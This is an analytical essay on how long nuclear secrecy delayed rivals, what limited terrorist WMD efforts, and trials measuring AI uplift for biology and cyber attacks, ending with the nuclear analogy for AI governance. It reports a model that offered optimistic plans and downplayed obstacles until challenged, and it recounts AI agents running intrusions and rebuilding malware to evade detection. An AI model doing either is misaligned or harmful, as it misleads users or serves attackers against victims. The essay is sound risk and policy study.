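In 1945 American officials disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and his deputy James Conant had warned the Secretary of War the previous autumn that any capable nation could catch up within a few years. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck gave a similar warning in June 1945. General Groves, who knew how much industry the project had needed, expected the Soviet Union to take far longer. From 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA, was responsible for forecasting. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its forecasts.

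| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Three or four years for any capable nation to catch up |
| 1945 | Groves | Up to twenty years |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
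| July 1948, repeated on 24 August 1949 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| **Actual test** | | **29 August 1949** |

The forecasts got worse as the analysts learned more, mostly because they underestimated the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals by 1946, but the analysts thought a shortage of ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from captured German scientists or from spies. Pre-war geological surveys had suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own, and the United States and Britain had bought up foreign sources of high-grade ore and restricted exports of equipment.

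The analysts had evidence that the estimate was wrong. From late 1946, a source inside a chemical plant in eastern Germany reported shipments to the Soviet Union of a purified metal, in quantities that only nuclear work could explain. The plant was sending more in a month than the United States produced in six years. Calculations from these shipments implied far more uranium than the surveys allowed, but the analysts trusted the surveys. They also based their timetable on the American project, although, as Steury notes, the Soviets had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

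An estimate of how long a secret or an embargo will last is only as good as the holder's knowledge of its rival. Soviet secrecy denied the Americans that knowledge. By March 1948, CIA officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union.

### What the spies saved

Stalin had good information about the Allied project long before he made much use of it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says the British report reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. A small project began in the autumn of 1942 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Stalin gave it unlimited resources only after Hiroshima.

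From then on, uranium was a serious bottleneck. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get enough. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the programme, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Kurchatov's original target for a bomb was 1947, but problems with the first plutonium reactor alone closed it for a year. The first test came two years after his target, though still early enough to shock Washington.

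Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and they copied it for their first test because they were in a hurry. Estimates of how much time he and the other spies saved vary, but not wildly:

- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), prepared by congressional staff, put the saving at 18 months as a minimum.
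- FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, mentions estimates of about two years.
- Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), reporting on Holloway's history, says that without espionage the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which implies a saving of roughly one and a half to three years.

The congressional staff had no access to Soviet records. They reasoned that spies had let the Soviets skip expensive false starts, such as the three enrichment plants the United States built before finding that one process was much better than the others. They also assumed that the Soviets had learned everything known to Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, though they had no proof that he had spied. Holloway had Soviet documents and interviews with people who had built the bomb, so his dates deserve more weight, but they are also estimates of what would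 have happened without spying.

These figures measure the time that secrecy would have gained without leaks, so the actual gain must be smaller. By the end of 1945 the Soviets had the most important information, but they still needed almost four years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Fully open publication would have helped more of their scientists, since Kurchatov could not tell most colleagues where his ideas came from. It would also have saved some checking, but it would not have got them uranium ore any sooner. Secrecy therefore seems more likely to have gained months than years.

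The hydrogen bomb is a better test of how much time a secret buys when it holds. Fuchs had passed on an early American concept, but not the one that eventually worked. Holloway thinks the Soviets found the successful principle themselves, and cites a letter of November 1955 in which Kurchatov and others told the leadership they did not know whether the Americans had come up with the same idea. The Soviet test came three years after the American one. Secrecy about the method had not concealed that there was one to find. Soviet leaders had approved a full effort within weeks of President Truman's public announcement, in early 1950, that the United States would pursue such a weapon. A large American test in 1954, whose fallout Soviet aircraft sampled, apparently spurred them on again.

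### How far knowledge spreads by itself

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of America's two nuclear weapons design centres, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with no weapons experience could design a bomb from public information. The laboratory hired young physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets, and asked them for a credible design. When they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it in writing, and experienced weapons staff calculated a result. After about three person-years of work over some two and a half years, the physicists had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

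By the mid-1960s, then, secrecy no longer stopped competent physicists from designing a bomb on paper. But the physicists in the experiment did not have to obtain fissile material, make parts or assemble them, which is most of the work in a real programme. They also had American libraries and computers, and the laboratory's answers spared them experiments that a real country would have had to run and might have got wrong. Not everyone who tries gets as far. In the 1970s a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, became famous for a bomb design drawn from public sources. According to Bernstein, Hans Bethe dismissed it as worthless.

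In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on the general principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced the account together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, even though Morland had never held a clearance. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would do less harm than wrongly helping another country to get the weapon. In September a local newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

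No appeal court ruled on whether the government had been right. The episode is fairly good evidence that an outsider could rediscover the principle, and that one injunction could not contain it once several people knew it. By suing, the government also confirmed to readers that Morland was close to the truth. There is less evidence that publication helped anyone build a weapon. The five countries that had certainly developed the hydrogen bomb had all done so by 1968, before the article appeared, and building a working device takes far more than knowing the general principle.

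A third case is the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Manhattan Project abandoned centrifuges, but Gernot Zippe, an Austrian held in the Soviet Union after the war, developed a far better model there. Bernstein writes that Zippe had never seen a centrifuge before and started with only an antiquated machine and some outdated literature. The Soviets released him in 1956. The following year he attended a conference in the Netherlands, realized his design was better than anything shown there, and went to work in the West.

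In 1960 the United States persuaded its allies to join it in classifying centrifuge research. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany carried on in secret and later pooled their work, and countries including Japan, India and Brazil also developed centrifuges. Pakistan's programme began with stolen designs, but R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that theft and foreign help are not necessary. A small team with ordinary engineering skills can build a basic centrifuge, so a state that wants one can generally get it despite secrecy and export controls. He thinks the number of nuclear states has stayed low mainly because most governments have not wanted the bomb.

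Kemp makes a strong case that classification could not deny centrifuges to a determined state, but his evidence bears less on whether it delayed them. Secrecy still delays a state if it has to spend several years developing a machine it might otherwise have bought or copied.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi give a reason to expect such losses in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depends on judgement that newcomers acquire over years by working with experienced people and seeing how designs perform in tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also note that the Soviets had a description of a working bomb, and Britain had people who had helped to build one, yet both took longer than the Manhattan Project. If explicit information were enough, copying should have been much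 quicker than inventing. They suggest that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would fade and the world would partly "uninvent" them.

The comparison of dates doesn't quite prove this, because most of the time went into building plants and producing material, and neither country could spend as much as the United States had. The Nth Country physicists also got further without experienced colleagues than the designers' accounts might suggest. But they never had to build anything, and building is where much of the tacit knowledge lies. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a second inventor has an easier time than the first, and that better commercial equipment can replace some of the skill. Zippe's career fits their argument rather well. He took his experience of building the machine across the border in 1956, and secrecy rules written for documents did little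 to restrict him.

### How Washington spent the monopoly

The most ambitious plan of the monopoly years aimed to prevent a nuclear arms race. In March 1946 a committee chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a board of advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. No nation would be allowed its own plant, so inspectors would not have to guess what one was for. If a government seized a plant on its territory, the others would have some warning before it could produce bombs. The committee and its advisers expected the American monopoly to be temporary and wanted an agreement while it still gave the United States something to offer.

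Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning bombs and destroying existing ones first, then holding talks about control. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks had effectively failed by 1948.

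A more generous offer might not have changed the outcome. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr's hope that early openness with Stalin could lead to cooperation, but ended it believing that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger and a Soviet bomb as the obvious remedy. Still, Holloway thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the weapon in 1945. He also finds it striking that the two governments held no substantive talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and the UN negotiations ten months later, by which time almost a quarter of the monopoly had passed.

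The United States did not turn its lead into much military or diplomatic advantage either. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the country had nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, and Fuchs had told Moscow how few there were. Washington never settled on a strategy for using the bombs to win concessions, and Soviet negotiators took a harder line to show that the bomb did not frighten them.

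The United States failed to predict the end of its nuclear monopoly, but one of its preparations, a system for detecting nuclear explosions, did work. *Security and Intelligence*, an official account of a committee's early work on atomic intelligence, records that the committee pressed from its first month for a system that could detect explosions anywhere in Europe or Asia. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the test in September 1949.

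### From nothing to about three years

The evidence suggests that secrecy delayed a large state determined to build the bomb by somewhere between nothing and about three years. Germany is at the bottom of the range because it had no bomb programme to delay. The Soviet fission bomb is probably near the bottom too, with a delay of months, because the secrets leaked and uranium was scarce. The top of the range comes from Holloway's estimate of when the Soviets would have had a bomb without espionage, and from the three-year gap between the first American and Soviet hydrogen bombs, though American secrecy can hardly account for all of that gap. Wellerstein said on a podcast, reported in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, that it was not clear that secrecy does much more than "slow things down a little bit". Secrecy may have delayed poorer states for longer, but its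 effects there are even harder to separate from those of a lack of industry or determination.

More archival work may shift these figures but is unlikely to narrow them much. Only a handful of countries have built the bomb, and no two started with the same industry, allies or stolen papers. The United States was also buying up uranium and blocking exports while it kept its research secret, so any of these could explain why a country got the bomb late. Secrecy may even have sped up other countries' work at times, as when the lack of fission papers in journals helped convince Flerov that the Americans were building a bomb. And a government that looked into nuclear weapons and gave up early, perhaps because it could not find out enough, would leave little evidence for historians.

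## What holds terrorist groups back, and how far does AI change it?

No terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, although the Nth Country Experiment showed in the 1960s that a few capable physicists could design one from public information. Terrorists face difficulties that most states do not. They own no mines or reactors, they can offer scientists little in return for the danger, and they have to hide the work from the police until it is finished.

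### Nuclear terrorism

In 1987 Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and four other veterans of the American weapons programme assessed whether terrorists could build a nuclear bomb. They thought a group with no experience of weapons work could make a crude one, but only if it obtained fissile material, had at least three or four specialists with skills ranging from physics to metallurgy, and prepared for a long time. Published sketches of bombs would be of little help, because a builder needs detailed drawings. They thought a sophisticated weapon was beyond a "fly-by-night terrorist group" (quoted in the University of Vermont's *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, a file of evidence for student debaters). They could, however, imagine a hostile government training a team to build one.

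Bunn and Wier similarly conclude in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* that a nuclear attack is potentially within reach of a well-organised and sophisticated group, though it would be among the hardest missions such a group could attempt. They see little reason to be confident that a highly capable group with enough nuclear material would fail. If they are right, the guards and locks on enriched uranium and plutonium now do more to prevent nuclear terrorism than secrecy about bomb design.

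Al-Qaeda's attempts to acquire a nuclear weapon fit this pattern. In the early 1990s, when the group was based in Sudan, a man there offered it uranium for 1.5 million dollars. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, concluded that al-Qaeda apparently bought a cylinder and then discovered that the uranium was fake. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden and his deputy met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan. One of them, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had worked on producing fissile material rather than designing weapons, and he reportedly told bin Laden that getting the material would be the hard part. A few months later the American invasion deprived al-Qaeda of the country where it could have continued such work undisturbed.

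### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had much of what other groups lack: assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a compound near Mount Fuji, followers with science degrees, and legal status as a religion, which made the police slow to investigate it. It also considered nuclear weapons but never acquired one. It bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it hoped to mine uranium, and one leader's notebook contained a question about the price of a warhead.

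*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs what the sect did with chemical and biological weapons. The research drew on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum's chemical programme partly succeeded. Its chief chemist, who had a master's degree, made small quantities of a nerve agent within months. The sect then spent heavily on a factory meant to produce it by the tonne, but the factory never ran properly. In June 1994 Aum used the agent in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground with an impure batch that its chemists had made in a hurry because the leaders expected a police raid. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Jean Pascal Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical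 and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in biology, led the sect's biological programme for several years, but it failed. The sect tried several times to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig explained the difference between chemical and biological work when he presented the study. He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

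Laboratory skill was only part of the problem. Danzig and colleagues found that both of Aum's programmes also struggled to spread the agents effectively. The sect's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the work, but distorted its judgement of its progress. Fear of the police also disrupted production, even though the police were not pursuing the sect very hard. Accidents and repeated failures did not deter its members. Danzig and colleagues compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, because most attempts come to nothing but one may succeed.

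Holding territory removes some of these obstacles. After Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it had free use of a university's laboratories. It made chemical weapons and used them in Iraq and Syria, but they killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs did.

After Aum's attacks, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Those predictions had not come true when *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited them some 25 years after the attacks. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because very few groups have tried. As with states and nuclear weapons, some of the restraint comes from a lack of interest, which is not a result of secrecy or AI policy.

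What the groups that did try lacked depended on the weapon. Al-Qaeda lacked nuclear material, which advice could not have supplied. Aum's chemists had enough knowledge and skill to make a small amount of their weapon but could not produce it on a large scale or spread it well. Its biologists could buy equipment and read the literature, but they seem to have lacked practical skill, including the ability to recognise what had gone wrong. A biological laboratory is also easier to hide. In *AI risks from non-state actors* (Chan), a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Michael O'Hanlon points out that laboratories and computers do not have the large, distinctive buildings that help inspectors find nuclear programmes. A good adviser might therefore make the most difference to a group like Aum in biology, and most research on AI uplift has concentrated on that field.

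### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of whether AI can supply such skill took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

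The participants worked in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them any biology, and they had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

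Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three of the trial's core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help more with one of these tasks, keeping human cells alive and growing. In the AI group 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

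The trial was too small to settle much about the core result, because hardly anyone succeeded. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is better evidence against a very large effect from AI than against a moderate one.

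Records of what people typed partly explain the disappointing results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when the task was to choose and assemble pieces of DNA, they often named the wrong sequences or supplies, and novices could not tell. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

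These models had seemed far more capable in written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Larger gains on paper

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used models of the same generation and tested only work done on a computer. It gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI answered about 17 per cent correctly, against 5 per cent for those with only the internet, so they were right about three and a half times as often. The study reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

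Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them did, so many participants must have ignored or spoiled good answers. AI made no measurable difference on one task, where the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. This suggests that much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding and interpreting the right literature.

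About 90 per cent of the AI group showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, which suggests that refusals hindered little of their work. But their questions came from academic tests, so this is weak evidence about how the safeguards would handle an openly malicious request.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found a similar gain. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus, compared with those using only the internet. The institute had some AI-written plans tested in a laboratory to check its scoring. As recently as January 2024, a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had found no significant difference between biological attack plans that people wrote with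 AI and without it.

The British institute has also studied practical work, though it has published less about this. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. That is difficult to interpret without a comparison group, since more than half of the people in Active Site's internet group also learned to grow human cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a mentor.

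### People with some training

AI developers run their own trials, usually on versions of their models without safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used its model Claude, and others had only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this trial but none for the six other developers it compared. Zhang and colleagues write that the uplift shown in Anthropic's trial contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

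To test Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the attempt. Plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, and the best plan still had two. A group with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. Each group had only six to twelve people, and Anthropic notes that even a perfect plan would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

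In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Expert graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to work. However, experts in the relevant fields could consistently use the model to build largely feasible scenarios. Several independently said it was most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this impression might be wrong, since people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

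Anthropic's September 2026 safety document for Mythos 5.1 describes a more encouraging use of the same abilities. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to defend crops against an engineered disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

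| Study | Who took part | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Mid-2025 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Mid-2025 | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Writing a laboratory plan | 2025 or earlier | 4.7 times the odds of a workable plan |
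| Anthropic, April 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Writing a laboratory plan | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 6.6 and 4.3 critical failures out of 18 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Five biologists with AI experts | Planning a defence of crops | Mythos 5.1 | Non-specialists nearly matched specialists |

Newer models have overtaken those in the first three rows. Several of these studies used the same virology test, and the scores give a rough idea of the change, although the set-ups differ. Experts scored 22 per cent and novices with mid-2025 models 28 per cent. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent alone, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58. Better answers to virology questions did not help the novices of 2025 much in the laboratory, so these scores don't predict what the same laboratory trial would find today. The trial's result is also over a year old and may not hold for current models.

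Anthropic's own judgement has become less reassuring. In 2025 it said it could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. By the release of Mythos 5 in 2026, it thought the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed the model below the threshold for help with entirely new kinds of weapon.

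That last judgement depends on only a few people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, points out that the assessment may have involved fewer than ten experts, of whom only three judged the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of the three compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of zero.

### Can a model stand in for a teacher?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons skills pass from person to person and fade when nobody passes them on. People who think AI weakens this barrier can reply that much of a mentor's help is diagnosis. When a student's cells die, someone experienced looks at the dish and suggests why. A model can do the same from a description or photograph, without the student having to explain what the cells are for. The UK AI Security Institute found the best models of 2025 up to 90 per cent better than human experts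 at giving this kind of advice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

The group without AI in Active Site's trial provides some support for this. More than half of these complete beginners learned to keep cells alive from web pages and videos, so some of the knowledge that scientists call tacit must already be available to people without a mentor. Models can also contribute to practical work when the people doing it are competent. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a harmless laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and the model introduced a new mechanism.

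Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, emphasise that an attacker who has advice from AI still has to obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and apply practical know-how, and that governments can guard those steps without controlling AI. Active Site's trial did not test the first two steps, because it gave participants a stocked laboratory. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into a single project, hide from anyone or spread what they made, which Aum found hard even with a budget of millions.

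Forecasters seem to agree that bench skill is only part of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though a doubling would still be serious.

For novices with 2025 models, the evidence favours Kapoor and Narayanan. The evidence is thinner for people like Aum's scientists, who had some training and plenty of money, because none of these trials put such people to work in a laboratory with a 2026 model. They would probably gain more than beginners, because they would know which questions to ask and would notice more of the mistakes. Anthropic found that errors by Mythos 5.1 were "more often caught by users who know how to challenge" it. The model also tended to offer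 optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until someone objected. That could have made matters worse for Aum, whose members were reluctant to contradict their leaders.

This is a problem for claims that AI can already bring unsophisticated groups up to expert level in biological weapons, as Chan writes. In the trials, beginners reached expert level on some written tests, which falls far short of making a weapon. The case for restricting a model's help with biology is stronger if the worry is a moderately skilled group with money, which may already have most of what the model cannot provide.

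### When the software does the work

A model with access to ordinary tools can carry out many steps of an attack on a computer network itself, so the gap between plan and execution is much narrower than the one that protects against biological attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. Models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. By then, one model had completed tasks that would normally require more than ten years of experience. These findings predate Mythos Preview by some months.

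Attackers' use of AI points in the same direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its tools and rebuild the tools that were detected. People still chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen.

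Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Another Anthropic study, of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, found that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. These are cases that one company noticed on its own service, and there is no control group to show what the same people would have managed without AI. Criminals were stealing customer data long before they had AI. Still, in every intrusion in the September report, the attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, which anyone could buy, rather than its strongest ones.

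Cyber and biological capabilities also differ in how much warning they give. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, argues that outsiders could see cyber capabilities coming because models passed recognisable milestones. In biology, it is harder to say in advance what level of capability would be dangerous, or to measure how close a model is to it. A mistake could also do more harm, because a pathogen can spread by itself. A developer may therefore have to decide whether to restrict a model's biological abilities before anyone can show that they are dangerous.

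### What terrorists have done with AI

There is much less public evidence of AI use by terrorist groups than by criminals and governments, and most of it concerns propaganda. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation that monitors extremist content, said it had found thousands of AI-generated items in terrorist and violent extremist channels. After Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, the group's supporters circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Such uses make propaganda easier to produce but do not give a group new weapons.

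Individuals have consulted chatbots before attacks. Police in Las Vegas said that the soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel there in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing. US prosecutors said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had used an AI chat service to look up explosives. The FBI called the Palm Springs bombing terrorism. Both men used conventional explosives, and information about these was available long before chatbots, so AI probably gave neither man an ability he could not have got elsewhere.

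Cases in biology have so far pointed towards states. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on five cases in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help making dangerous viruses more potent. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing dual-use research and routinely evading its access controls, but not as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. The article also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70 per cent thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years.

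The categories of terrorist, criminal and state sometimes overlap. Several armed movements that the US government lists as terrorist organisations govern territory. Anthropic's report also covers politically motivated individuals, including a hacktivist who used stolen access to AI models to attack several victims.

It is hard to judge how much terrorist use of AI has gone unnoticed. Nearly all the cases above came to light because a developer was monitoring its own service or police investigated after an attack. A group that wanted to work unobserved would have good reason to run an open-weight model on a private computer.

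## Which features of the nuclear case carry over to AI?

People who build AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. According to Daalder's *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has likened the most powerful systems to nuclear material that could go into a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works commonly point out that both technologies are dual-use, grew out of scientific breakthroughs and matter to the balance of power.

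Whether anyone can restrict access to AI depends less on those similarities than on whether AI shares the conditions that helped nuclear controls work. Bombs required a scarce material that few countries could produce. Inspectors could at least sometimes tell civilian from military work. Copying a bomb was slow and expensive, and the amount of material needed stayed roughly the same over time. Governments owned the weapons, and the people keeping the secrets mostly agreed on whom to keep them from.

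### The case for treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest argument for the analogy. It proposes that states keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, by adapting three existing kinds of control on weapons of mass destruction.

- *Compute security* covers the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The goal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the records put them. Chips could also report their location and shut down if someone moved them to the wrong country.
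- *Information security* protects weights and research ideas, as governments protect weapon designs.
- *AI security* means safeguards on the models that the public uses. The model here is the companies that make DNA to order and screen requests for dangerous sequences. Developers would check customers' identities, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not.

Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible to make an AI company secure against a superpower's spies, so their proposal does not try to keep AI from China. They write that a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that driving them out would hurt the companies more than it helped. They would rather deter rival states by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. Under their proposal, information security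 only has to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak weights out of conviction. They worry more about publication than about theft by a rival power, because published weights are permanently available to everyone. They therefore suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

Keeping track of AI chips is a sensible aim, judging by the nuclear case. Secrecy did little to stop determined states from getting nuclear weapons, but guarding fissile material has seriously hindered terrorists. Rivals have also cooperated to guard it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material under the Nunn–Lugar programme, because neither country wanted it stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to have the same interest in tracking chips.

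### A bottleneck for training

Klyman and Piliero (2024) criticize the nuclear analogy in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), but they agree that both technologies need finite physical inputs, such as uranium. They estimate that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. The supply chain is even more concentrated, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

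Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, do not think this is enough. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of weaker hardware. Hatz, citing Sastry and colleagues, notes that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

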